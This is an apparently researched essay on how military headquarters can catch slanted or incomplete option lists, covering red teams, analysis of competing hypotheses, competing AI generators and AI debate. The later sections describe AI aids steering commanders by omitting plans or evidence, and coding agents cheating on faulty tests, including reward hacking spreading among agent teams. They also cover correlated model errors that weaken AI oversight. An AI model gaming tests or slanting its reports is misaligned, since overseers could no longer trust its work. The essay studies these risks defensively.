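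The content of the warnings may matter more. According to the letter's summary, the unit argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation, because Israel was improving its relations with Saudi Arabia and the rival Palestinian Authority was recovering. A reader could accept all of that and still expect only another round of rockets. The military's own investigations concluded that the main failure was that nobody at any level considered a mass invasion, according to The Jerusalem Post. The unit had challenged the favoured belief without raising that possibility.

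In 2022, Israeli intelligence officers obtained a Hamas plan for a mass invasion and judged it too ambitious for Hamas to carry out. In 2023, a sergeant in the signals intelligence unit warned senior officers that Hamas was rehearsing the plan. A lieutenant colonel replied, "It sounds imaginary to me", according to a study from IDA, an American defence research institute. The warning was specific, and nobody had appointed the sergeant to disagree. Sincere dissent may stimulate thought among equals in a laboratory, but senior officers can still dismiss it when it comes from someone of lower rank.

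*Bringing Politics Back In* is pessimistic about all such arrangements. It argues that devil's advocates "have failed again and again" because hierarchy and routine wear them down. It adds that Israel's political leaders in 2023 had their own reasons to like the prevailing view, whereas Prime Minister Golda Meir and her defence minister, Moshe Dayan, repeatedly questioned their intelligence chiefs in the days before the 1973 attack. Their questions did not protect them either, because both trusted a secret listening system to give warning, and the head of military intelligence had not told them that it was switched off.

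We can't tell from one disaster how often the unit helped over fifty years, because a wrong assessment rarely becomes news if someone corrects it in time. The Israeli military has decided to strengthen the unit by extending its authority to all of military intelligence and raising the rank of its head to brigadier general, All Israel News reports. The higher rank should make the unit harder to ignore. But dozens of reservists have since complained to the state comptroller that military intelligence still stifles dissent, according to Ynet's *Israeli intelligence reservists allege IDF stuck in pre-October 7 mindset, demand accountability*.

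### What gives a red team influence

Official advice on red teams mostly concerns their place in the organisation. *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), a review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, warns that a red team can lose its independence to the bureaucracy it is meant to challenge. It can also be so far from the decision, or have so little contact with the planners, that they treat it as one more outside critic. The British Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Guide* (2013) stresses that the work must reach the decision-maker on time. Such documents report experience without testing it, and controlled comparisons of well-placed and badly placed red teams seem to be lacking.

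Johnson's presidency offers a rough comparison. Early in 1968 his generals asked for about 206,000 more troops. Clark Clifford, the new defence secretary, led the group that considered the request. He recalled in *A Viet Nam Reappraisal* (1969) that the group was told to work out how to supply the troops. But the group also asked whether more troops would achieve anything. In late March a panel of former officials, including Ball, told Johnson in person that he should begin to disengage. Most of them had supported the war a few months earlier. Within a week Johnson cut back the bombing, and he never sent most of the troops.

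These advisers met the president before he had settled the question, most of them had no post to lose, and they had really changed their minds. A large communist offensive in January had also shaken American confidence, and it may have moved Johnson more than any panel did.

A red team can also be right and independent-minded yet achieve little because nobody has to act on its findings. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Federal Aviation Administration had a red team that tried to smuggle weapons and mock explosives past airport security. Bogdan Dzakovic, one of its leaders, told the 9/11 Commission that the team had succeeded in up to 90 percent of its attempts and that managers had not fixed the weaknesses.

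A duty to reply is meant to prevent this. The State Department created a "dissent channel" in 1971, during the Vietnam War. Staff can use it to send contrary views to senior leaders without fear of retaliation, and the department's rules promise a substantive answer, normally within 30 to 60 working days. The Cipher Brief recommends something similar for intelligence agencies. A commander with an hour to decide needs a quicker version. The red team could submit only its three most important objections, and the commander or a deputy would write a one-line answer to each before approving the plan.

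Written answers can also become a formality, but they leave a record, so someone can count how often objections changed a plan. Suppose a competent red team ought to change about one plan in ten. The chance that it would change none of 50 plans is 0.9^50, or about one in 200. A headquarters that finds a year of objections and no changes should ask whether its plans were good enough to need none, the team has become too polite, or the answers are empty.

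Critics who depend on the planners for promotion also have a reason to go easy on them. A headquarters could have someone outside the planning staff write the critics' evaluations. It could also keep each posting short, so that officers don't become known only for contradicting colleagues.

### A critic will not supply the missing plan unasked

Even an excellent red team may do little to help a commander whose list of options is incomplete. In the running example, the commander's ideal level of force is 40, and doing nothing amounts to a level of 10. The aid lists plans at 70, 85 and 95 but omits one at 45. If the red team discredits the two larger plans, the commander is left with the plan at 70, the outcome the aid was steering toward. If it discredits all three, the commander does nothing, which is no better than the plan at 70 by the commander's own measure.

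Attacking the aid's plans does help if the aid has described them falsely. If the plan listed at 70 is really 80, a red team that discovers this saves the commander from a choice worse than doing nothing. But the plan at 45 would be far better than that plan or doing nothing, and only someone whose job includes looking for it is likely to find it.

The red team's written instructions therefore matter a lot. "Find the weaknesses in these three plans" limits the team to the options the aid listed. A better instruction would be to question the assumptions that all three plans share, and to produce at least one feasible plan that the commander might prefer if some of those assumptions are wrong. This applies dialectical inquiry to the whole list. The British guide includes identifying alternative options in a red team's job, so this wider task is already established, though a hurried staff may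 leave it out.

President Eisenhower took this further in 1953 with Project Solarium, a review of policy towards the Soviet Union. Three teams each worked out a different strategy and made the best case for it, and he heard all three on the same day. No team had to criticise another team's plan. The policy that followed drew most heavily on the team that favoured continuing the existing policy of containment, but Eisenhower had real alternatives to compare it with.

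A red team that writes its own plan needs more time than one that only criticises, and the same tools and information as a separate planning cell. It may also become attached to its plan, in which case the original planners should get the chance to criticise it.

Groups can also draw on real dissent, not only the appointed kind. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues asked 135 groups of three to choose among four job candidates, after dividing the information so that no member could identify the best one alone. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong favourite hardly ever chose the best candidate. Groups that disagreed did better, even when every member's first choice was wrong. Disagreement helped people recognise a good option they had undervalued. Because the best candidate was on everyone's list from the start, the experiment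 could not show whether disagreement would also help people think of options missing from the list.

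## Do structured analytic techniques catch a slanted or incomplete list?

Red teams depend on people who are willing to disagree. Intelligence services have also tried to build disagreement into structured analytic techniques, which are written procedures that an analyst can follow alone. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* presents them as a way to cope with the limits of the human mind, incomplete information, and adversaries who hide their intentions.

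American analysts could choose whether to use these techniques until two failures changed official attitudes: the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the false belief in 2003 that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. In 2004, Congress passed a law requiring analysts to use the techniques. Even so, when a researcher later surveyed 80 analysts at one American agency, a third said they never used them.

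### Analysis of competing hypotheses

The best-known technique is *analysis of competing hypotheses*, or ACH. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, set it out in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter of his 1999 book on the psychology of intelligence work. It compares explanations instead of plans, but a commander's plans often depend on an explanation of what the enemy is doing, and an aid can leave out an explanation as easily as a plan. The method has eight steps:

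1. List every reasonable hypothesis, preferably in a group with varied backgrounds.
2. List the evidence, including assumptions and anything that ought to be visible but isn't.
3. Draw a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence. Work along each row, marking whether the evidence fits each hypothesis.
4. Reword, add or combine hypotheses, and delete evidence that doesn't help to tell them apart.
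5. Provisionally prefer the hypothesis with the least evidence against it.
6. Check whether the conclusion depends on a few items that could be wrong or planted.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, not only the favourite.
8. Name future events that would show the conclusion to be mistaken.

Heuer counts the evidence against a hypothesis because the evidence for it often fits other hypotheses too. A high temperature, for example, shows that a patient is ill, but it fits so many illnesses that it hardly helps a doctor choose among them.

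### A matrix without the right answer

Heuer warned that analysts cannot choose the correct hypothesis if they never think of it. An invented case shows how the method works when the correct hypothesis is missing. Thirty trucks gather overnight in an enemy-held town to evacuate civilians, but the aid lists only three other explanations. Evidence scores 0 if it fits a hypothesis, −1 if it counts against it, and −2 if it counts strongly against it.

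| Evidence | Preparing an attack | Routine resupply | Moving a headquarters | Evacuating civilians (not listed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirty trucks came in one night | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| The trucks arrived empty | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| No radio vehicles came with them | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| They are parked facing away from the front | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Household goods are stacked nearby | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
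| Total | −2 | −4 | −3 | 0 |

Among the listed hypotheses, an attack has the least evidence against it. In the sixth step, the staff would notice that resupply would tie with an attack if the report of empty trucks were wrong. They would check the report, find it true and become more confident in the wrong answer.

The fourth step can remove the best clue that the list of hypotheses is incomplete. The household goods count equally against all three listed hypotheses, so an analyst might delete that row because it doesn't help rank them. Heuer advises keeping deleted items on a separate list, which a headquarters could search for anything that fits none of the hypotheses.

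Adding a column for "something else" doesn't work well either. Almost no evidence contradicts a hypothesis that vague, so it would usually win. An aid could exploit the same weakness by describing its favoured explanation as "hostile activity" instead of "preparing an attack", which might remove both of the marks against it.

Heuer says analysts should not dismiss the possibility of deception just because they see no sign of it, since a well-planned deception leaves few signs. But a hypothesis that predicts an absence of evidence is hard to contradict, so analysts who added "the AI is deceiving us" to every matrix of hypotheses might never be able to rule it out.

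### Fifty analysts and four tribes

*The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports the most informative test, which used 50 British intelligence analysts with about 14 months' experience on average. Half of them, chosen at random, took a half-day course in ACH and then had to use it. The others worked however they liked and took the course afterwards.

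All 50 participants had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics, such as speaking a certain language, were in each tribe. The man had taken a truth serum, so they could assume he wasn't lying. If the characteristics were independent, he had a 46 percent chance of belonging to the Conda tribe and a 31 percent chance of belonging to the next most likely tribe.

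| | Used ACH | Worked freely |
|---|---|---|
| Considered all 12 characteristics | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Took account of the tribes' sizes | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Checked how far the answer depended on assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Named the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

The analysts who used ACH considered more of the evidence and tested their conclusions more often, but they were no more accurate. One likely reason is that ACH has no step for considering how common each possibility is. The Acanda tribe made up 5 percent of the population, and the man had an 8 percent chance of belonging to it. An analyst who ignored the tribes' sizes but did everything else correctly would have put that chance at about 35 percent, about the same as his chance of being Conda.

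The analysts also gave a separate probability for each tribe. Each analyst's probabilities should have added up to 100 percent, but the totals averaged 177 percent in the ACH group and 154 percent in the other, a difference that could be due to chance. Correcting the estimates afterwards did much more for accuracy than the training. Adjusting each person's figures to total 100 percent and then averaging all 50 sets reduced the typical error from 23 percentage points to 9, and averaging just two or three analysts' figures gave most of the benefit of averaging. A headquarters could do this with officers' estimates in seconds, but averaging can't add a hypothesis that nobody listed.

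Just 5 of the 25 ACH users followed the rule of counting only the evidence against each hypothesis, so the experiment mostly tested the method as trained people use it. Because all participants received reliable evidence and the complete list of hypotheses, the experiment can't show whether ACH helps people notice an omission. But it gives little reason to rely on ACH for the easier job of judging a complete list.

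Other tests are mostly small. An early comparison by Robert Folker, an Air Force sergeant, found advantages for ACH over less formal approaches, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2006). Dhami and colleagues review a 2008 experiment with 24 people in which ACH reduced *confirmation bias*, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes, but only among people without experience as analysts. The version that Britain's Cabinet Office taught had no significant effect on confirmation bias or on the influence of the order in which people read the evidence. *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (2021) found no bias towards guilt for ACH to correct, and the participants seem to have applied the method badly.

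### Noise, and the case for a written record

Welton Chang, Elissabeth Berdini, David Mandel and Philip Tetlock argued more broadly in *Restructuring Structured Analytic Techniques in Intelligence* (2018) that the techniques treat biases as if they ran in only one direction. A procedure designed to make overconfident analysts doubt themselves will do harm if they are already underconfident, and a study of real strategic forecasts by intelligence analysts found such underconfidence.

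They also argued that the techniques can add *noise*, meaning random differences between judgements that ought to agree. Suppose five items of evidence count weakly against hypothesis A, and three count somewhat more strongly against hypothesis B. Every analyst scores the weak items −1 each, so A totals −5. An analyst who readily gives −2 scores B at −6 and prefers A, while one who saves −2 for extreme cases scores B at −3 and prefers B, even though the two agree about the evidence. In the tribe experiment, only 1 of the 25 ACH users applied the scoring scale consistently.

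Defenders put more weight on how the techniques let other people see an analyst's reasoning. Gustafson argues in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military* that they make analysts spell out their reasoning and examine alternatives. Heuer likewise valued the matrix as an audit trail, and told analysts that "You, not the matrix, must make the decision." In the tribe experiment, however, 9 of the 25 ACH users reached conclusions that their own matrices did not support. A reviewer could at least see that mismatch and ask about it, which is impossible when an analyst writes nothing down.

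A review of real intelligence reports offers some support for the techniques' defenders. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2016) found that American agencies were using the techniques more and more but had hardly evaluated them. In a pilot study for the research organisation RAND, Artner and colleagues read 63 finished intelligence products. Those that used the techniques generally covered a broader range of possible outcomes, though some did not make their key assumptions or logic clear.

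A broader report is less likely to leave out the right answer. But the techniques in the pilot study were not assigned at random. Analysts may have chosen them for subjects that were already open-ended, which would also make the reports broader. The study also did not show that the broader reports were more accurate.

### Techniques for finding what is absent

In a *key assumptions check*, analysts write down what must be true for their conclusion to hold, then ask how each assumption could be false. In the truck example, one assumption is that any large convoy near the front is military. Once somebody writes that down, an evacuation is an obvious alternative explanation. But people may not think to list an assumption they all share. Features shared by the listed plans can reveal such assumptions. If all three plans begin today and use explosives, the staff can ask for one that begins tomorrow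 and one that uses no explosives.

War on the Rocks' *Why Tradecraft Will Not Save Intelligence Analysis* argues that neither a key assumptions check nor analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) can replace expertise. An officer who knows nothing about how the enemy treats civilians may not question the assumption about convoys. Controlled tests of key assumptions checks seem to be lacking.

In a *premortem*, which the psychologist Gary Klein popularised, a team imagines that its plan has already failed and each member writes down why. Klein drew on *Back to the Future* (1989), in which Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people produced more reasons for an event when they treated it as certain. Whether people placed the event in the past or the future mattered less. In 2010 Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the premortem on a plan for a flu epidemic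 and found that it reduced people's confidence in the plan more than other ways of criticising the plan did.

Lower confidence is useful if the plan is bad and harmful if it is good. A premortem, like a red team's criticism, may not produce a new plan. A commander could change the exercise to ask directly for the missing option: "A year from now, we learn that there was a much better plan than any of these three. What was it?" This version appears to be untested.

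*Systematic enumeration* relies less on inspiration. The staff break the problem into factors, list the possible values of each and combine them. For a dangerous target, they might write:

- Action: strike, capture, jam communications or watch
- Time: now, tonight or after the target leaves town
- Means: aircraft, ground troops or local police

These make 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 combinations, some of them impossible. If the aid's three plans are all immediate air strikes, the staff can see that the plans cover only one of the 36. The staff can broaden the list without developing the other 35, because four plans are enough to include every value at least once: an air strike now, a capture by ground troops tonight, jamming from the air after the target leaves town, and surveillance by local police now.

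In Quadrant Crunching, analysts reverse the assumptions behind the leading hypothesis and combine the results in two-by-two grids. The technique appears in the handbook by Heuer and Randolph Pherson that *Notes on Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis* (2021) excerpts. Heuer and Pherson believe that such steps produce more new ideas than any unstructured group discussion.

Enumeration can still miss whatever the factors leave out, as we would expect from the fault-tree experiments. If the aid lists only four kinds of strike as the possible actions, the staff can fill in every combination without considering surveillance.

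### When an AI applies the techniques

An AI system can fill in thousands of cells, which removes the practical objection that these methods are tedious. In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the techniques improve the hypotheses that AI systems propose. They removed the conclusions from 988 cases drawn from documents such as accident reports, company filings and scientific papers. Fifteen language models then proposed hypotheses, first directly and then with a library of 12 structured techniques that included ACH and brainstorming. Another AI model compared the answers in pairs, and its rankings of the models agreed closely with those of human experts.

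The techniques raised the overall ratings of nine models and lowered those of six, mostly by small amounts. The weakest model gained the most, as its share of comparisons won rose from 12 to 21 percent. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the strongest, fell the most, from 72 to 57 percent.

The averages combine two kinds of task with different results. In finance, computer failures and accident investigation, where models could list several hypotheses, 11 of the 15 models did better with the techniques. In the scientific subjects, where they had to give a single hypothesis, 12 did worse. The techniques may therefore be better for broadening a list than for choosing from it. However, the ratings measured how good the hypotheses looked, not whether they were true.

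Zhong and colleagues also read some of the models' working and found that a model would identify several plausible explanations while applying the techniques, then leave some out of its final answer. They call this problem *candidate compression*. The working is therefore worth keeping, like a log of rejected plans, so that an independent reviewer can compare it with the final list.

That comparison reveals little if the aid's working is slanted. In the truck example, an aid biased toward a strike could leave out the household goods and the direction the trucks are parked. The matrix would then show −3 for resupply, −2 for moving a headquarters, and no evidence against an attack. Every remaining cell would be accurate, and the neat table might persuade a commander more than a bare assertion would.

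The staff can keep some protection by doing part of the analysis themselves. They could write the hypotheses and note what they would expect to see if each were true, before they look at the aid's evidence. An evacuation, for example, would involve families and luggage, so someone should look for both. They could then check the few decisive items against the original reports, as Heuer recommends, and look through a sample of drone video for anything the aid did not list.

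## Do several competing AI generators produce a fuller list?

Searching raw reports for what an aid left out takes officers' time. A headquarters might save some of that time by having several AI systems each draw up plans for the same decision, since one might include what another missed. If these systems have aims of their own, competition might also limit how far any of them can steer the commander. Romer and Rosenthal left open whether competition would have this effect in their model of budget votes.

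### When rivals bring out the facts

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) studies people who try to influence a decision by supplying verifiable facts. Competition between them may be unnecessary if the decision-maker is well informed and suspicious enough, as in the unravelling argument. Competition does not generally protect an unsophisticated decision-maker, but it can make up for a lack of knowledge and suspicion if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, because one party will then want to show what another would rather hide.

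In the running example, a single aid that aims for as much force as possible can get 70 from a commander whose ideal is 40. Suppose two aids each submit one plan, and the commander takes the one closer to 40. If both aim for as much force as possible, both can submit 70, and neither gains by submitting less. If one instead aims for as little force as possible, it can beat 70 by submitting 20. A plan at 55 would beat 20, and a plan at 30 would beat 55. Only a plan at 40 cannot be beaten. A second aid therefore helps a great deal if it wants the opposite of what the first wants, but may not help at all if both have the same aim.

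Ravindran and Cui (2020) likewise found in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* that persuaders with exactly opposed interests reveal everything in most cases.

Competition can also reduce what people learn. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, give the example of two firms whose drugs each work well for 20 percent of patients. Half the patients always buy the drug that looks better, and the other half buy only if a drug is more likely than not to work for them. Each firm can either publish results that tell patients whether its drug will work for them or stay silent. The table shows the shares of patients who buy from firm 1 and firm 2, in that order.

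| | Firm 2 stays silent | Firm 2 publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 stays silent | 25%, 25% | 40%, 20% |
| Firm 1 publishes | 20%, 40% | 34%, 34% |

Each drug firm sells more by staying silent, whatever its rival does, so neither publishes and patients learn nothing. If the firms cooperated, both would publish. Full disclosure also becomes a stable outcome if each firm can test the other's drug. Gentzkow and Kamenica proved that competition is guaranteed not to reduce information, whatever the parties want, only if each party could reveal alone anything that all of them could reveal together. A headquarters should therefore let each generator report on its rivals' plans as well as its own. It should also collect the reports at the same time, because parties who report in turn may withhold information to keep others from revealing more.

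Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, applied this kind of reasoning to AI systems. No single system has to share the user's aims, as long as some weighted mix of the systems' aims comes close to the user's. Their example is a doctor who consults several models, each slanted towards one company's drugs. The slants cancel out on average, so competition can serve the doctor about as well as a single unslanted model. The approach would fail if every model overrated drugs compared with surgery.

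In all these models, the chooser already knows the possible actions and lacks only facts about them. Competition among generators cannot reveal a plan that none of them has found.

### The arithmetic of a shared blind spot

Suppose each generator misses the key option in 30 percent of decisions. If their misses are independent, three generators all miss it in 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7 percent of decisions.

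Now suppose that 20 of those 30 percentage points come from a blind spot that all the generators share, such as a type of plan that hardly appears in any training data. In the other 80 percent of decisions, each generator misses the option independently 12.5 percent of the time, which brings its total back to 30 percent. All three then miss it in

0.20 + 0.80 × 0.125³ ≈ 20.2 percent of decisions.

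| Number of generators | All miss it: no shared blind spot | All miss it: 5 of the 30 points shared | All miss it: 20 of the 30 points shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 11.6% | 21.3% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 6.7% | 20.2% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 5.1% | 20.0% |

When the generators share a large blind spot, adding a second provides most of the benefit and adding a fifth provides almost none. With three generators, reducing the overlap from 20 points to 5 helps far more than adding two more generators.

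### How similar are the models' mistakes?

Language models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) used a different measure and found the same trend among 130 models.

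The pattern continued in 2026. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one contradicts the other. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced less than one such item. Kohli estimated the number of independent votes as

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r),

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes, and no number of similar judges could bring it above 2.6. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from three developers had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By Kohli's formula, three such models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, and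 three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.1.

These studies mostly used questions with right or wrong answers, but planning is more open-ended. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Jiang, Chai and colleagues, tested open-ended requests. They asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and most answers compared time to a river. Jiang and colleagues warned that combining models may not produce real diversity.

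Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that this evidence is weaker than it looks. The original study had no comparable answers from people, and people have also likened time to a river since antiquity. Its similarity measure also gave high scores to many pairs of answers that expressed different ideas. But when Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the test with 15 newer models, 80.5 percent of the answers still mentioned a river. Among answers that offered just one metaphor, 85 percent did, so three of those picked at random would all mention a river about 62 percent of the time.

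### Finding the answer without agreeing on it

Similar errors across models harm a majority vote more than a combined list, because the list needs only one model to include the right answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models. The best one answered 90.5 percent of the questions correctly, while a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, so a list of all their answers would have included the right one that often.

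These were multiple-choice questions, so some of the right answers may have been lucky guesses. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that all the models failed on the same 12.7 percent of graduate-level science questions when they had to write their own answers instead of choosing from a list. A commander's problem doesn't come with a list of answers, so this higher failure rate is probably the better guide.

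Chen also showed that comparing generators two at a time can hide how often they all fail. All 67 models were wrong on 5.2 percent of a set of mathematics problems, more than twice the 2.3 percent that Chen predicted from the correlations between pairs. That figure rests on only 17 problems, but simple arithmetic shows how a gap can arise. If three generators each miss the key option in 50 of 100 decisions, and each pair misses it together in 25, all three could miss it together in anywhere from 0 to 25.

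| Who misses the option | Number of decisions, case 1 | Number of decisions, case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 25 | 0 |
| Exactly one generator | 0 | 75 |
| Exactly two generators | 75 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 25 |

The figures for each generator and each pair are identical in both cases, but in case 2 the commander doesn't see the option in a quarter of decisions. A headquarters should therefore count directly how often all its generators miss a plan that experts consider good. It needs a fair number of past decisions to do this because a small sample could easily contain no such miss, as with samples of rejected plans.

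### Keeping the generators apart

Generators that can read each other's work may copy it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested how cheating spreads among AI agents. Each coding problem had one faulty test, so the agents' code could pass only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. Of the agents working alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams with a shared record of past submissions, 94 percent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

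Showing agents a cheat still influenced them after it was rejected. In one experiment, an AI reviewer turned down nearly every cheat, but 34 percent of the agents that saw the rejected cheat in the record still cheated. Models differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

Something similar happened at Google DeepMind, where 100 agents were working on 71 mathematical conjectures. One agent found a flaw in the grading program, and the trick spread in 27 minutes, according to *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026).

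A generator that sees which plans a headquarters accepts might copy them, which would narrow the list even if no generator cheated. The safest arrangement is probably to keep each generator from seeing the others' plans, or the commander's reactions, until all of them have submitted. Each decision should also start in a new session. In Vaid's experiments, agents that had seen an accepted cheat often cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation (70 percent, compared with 32 percent of the others). The difference largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes. These experiments involved passing faulty tests, which is a different task from drawing up plans.

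Isolating agents also prevents them from warning each other about cheating. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, warnings from honest agents held cheating to 12 percent after three rounds, compared with 30 percent without the warnings. About a quarter of DeepMind's agents reported the cheating. A headquarters can keep some of this benefit by letting the generators inspect each other's plans after the deadline.

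### Ways to make generators differ

Buying from different developers may do little to produce different plans. In data from Kim and colleagues, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about 2 to 7 percentage points more often than otherwise similar models from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.9 percent of the time when both were wrong, although neither company had disclosed a connection. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) did not show that models from the same family had more similar errors than other models. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), deliberately choosing varied models gave at best a small improvement, which could be due to chance.

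Different models are still better than copies of one model. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) found that copies fail together far more often than independent systems would. Mixing models removed these extra shared failures, but not the ones caused by problems that are hard for all the models.

Changing the prompt is cheaper than adding another generator. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked for less obvious metaphors, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent, but the number of distinct ideas did not clearly increase. Asking for several ideas at once looks more promising. Some models offered a menu of metaphors without being asked, and 26 of the 37 comparisons in the collection appeared only in those menus. A headquarters could ask each generator for ten plans that differ in kind before it pays for another generator.

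The generators could also have different objectives. One might look for the plan with the fewest civilian deaths, another for the fastest, and another for the easiest to reverse. Collina and colleagues offer indirect support for this approach. They reworded one set of instructions 100 times to imitate imperfectly aligned models, and found that a weighted mix of the resulting judgements came closer to the target than any single version did. But the models judged cases they were given, so the study does not show that different objectives lead to new plans.

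Giving the generators different data can remove blind spots that no change of prompt will fix. At least one generator, like a separate planning cell, should work from reports that have not passed through the system that feeds the others.

A search program that isn't a language model may differ most from the other generators, because it can combine every action, time and means on a list, including combinations that rarely appear in written plans. Its gaps come from the factors and rules its designers chose rather than from training text, so they should overlap less with a language model's gaps. Like the airline pilots' route-search tool, it still depends on its data. There seem to be no trials that compare these methods by how many good plans they add to a commander's list.

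### Who cuts twelve plans to three?

If three generators each produce four plans, someone has to shorten the list of twelve. Whoever does so has the power over the options that the headquarters was trying to divide.

A vote among the generators is a poor way to choose, because it removes any plan that only one of them produces. Finding those plans is the reason for adding generators.

Asking another AI to choose has similar problems. Chen gave a language model a summary of each candidate model's strengths and asked it to pick the best one for each question. It picked the same model every time, so it gained nothing over using that model alone. AI judges also favour models that resemble them. In one case from Goel and colleagues, a large Qwen model rated a small Qwen model's answers as 71 percent correct and a Llama model's as 67 percent, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice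 version of the test (51 percent against 41). Kim and colleagues point out that a judge can't credit a right answer to a question it gets wrong itself. An AI that merges lists may therefore discard a good plan for the same reason it would never have proposed it.

A fixed rule leaves less room for steering. Each generator could have one guaranteed place on the commander's list and fill it with its own top-ranked plan. Suppose two generators lean towards force and submit plans at 70 and 85, while an independent one submits a plan at 45. The commander sees all three and picks the plan at 45, which the other two generators can't remove. A random draw of three of the twelve plans would include the plan at 45 only a quarter of the time. The rule fails if the independent generator ranks its best plan second, so the screen could also show the other nine plans in one line each.

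Duplicates will waste some of the guaranteed places. When two plans are nearly the same, a staff officer can replace one with the next choice from the generator that produced it, but should keep both versions on file because merging plans can hide a good one.

### The cost of a longer list

Running more models is fairly cheap. Chen's main experiments, some of which used all 67 models, cost about $270. A headquarters would pay much more to approve several systems for secret networks and to give each its own data. The larger burden falls on the people who read the plans. At three minutes per plan, reading twelve takes 36 minutes, compared with nine minutes for three.

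A self-interested generator could exploit this limit on attention by submitting 200 plans that differ only in their take-off time. Gentzkow and Kamenica assume that nobody can drown out the others with useless messages like these. To prevent it, the headquarters should set the same maximum number of plans for every generator.

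## Can AI advocates arguing against each other expose a one-sided list?

A cap on each generator's plans keeps the list short, but the commander still has to judge descriptions that an AI system wrote. A headquarters could ask a second system to attack them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a game of this kind to help people supervise systems that know more than they do:

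1. Two AI models see the same question, and each states an answer. Both may give the same one.
2. They take turns making short statements.
3. A human judge decides which model gave the most useful true information.
4. One model's win is the other's loss.

Proponents of debate hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, a model trying to win does best by telling the truth, even when the judge could not have worked out the answer alone.

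### An argument about a strike

Suppose the aid recommends a 15:00 strike and estimates that it will kill one civilian. A second model argues that this estimate assumes the market beside the target is closed. The aid responds that the market closes at 14:00. The second model then presents a drone image from 15:10 the previous day that shows the stalls open. The commander can settle the point by looking at the image, without knowing how the software estimates deaths.

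The commander follows only one line of argument because the opponent picks the assumption that looks weakest. Under the 2018 rules, one proven flaw is enough to win. A commander should be less strict, since a plan with one wrong assumption may still be better than the alternatives.

Irving and colleagues tested a simple version of this kind of debate with images of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels to a third program, the judge. One argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The judge recognised 59.4 percent of digits from six random pixels, but when the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest program won 88.9 percent of debates. That fell to 74.4 percent when the dishonest program did not have to declare its false answer at the start, so debaters should commit to a position before they argue.

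The debate game was meant mainly for training. A model would play it many times, learn that honesty wins, and then answer questions without an opponent. A headquarters that has two already trained models argue uses the same format but skips the training that is supposed to teach models that honesty wins.

### Debate against a single adviser

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked judges questions about science-fiction stories that the judges could not read. Two AI debaters who had the story argued for different answers over three rounds, and software marked which of their quotations from it were genuine. For comparison, a single AI adviser argued for one answer while the judge asked questions. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports that earlier debates of one or two rounds on such stories had not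 significantly helped judges.

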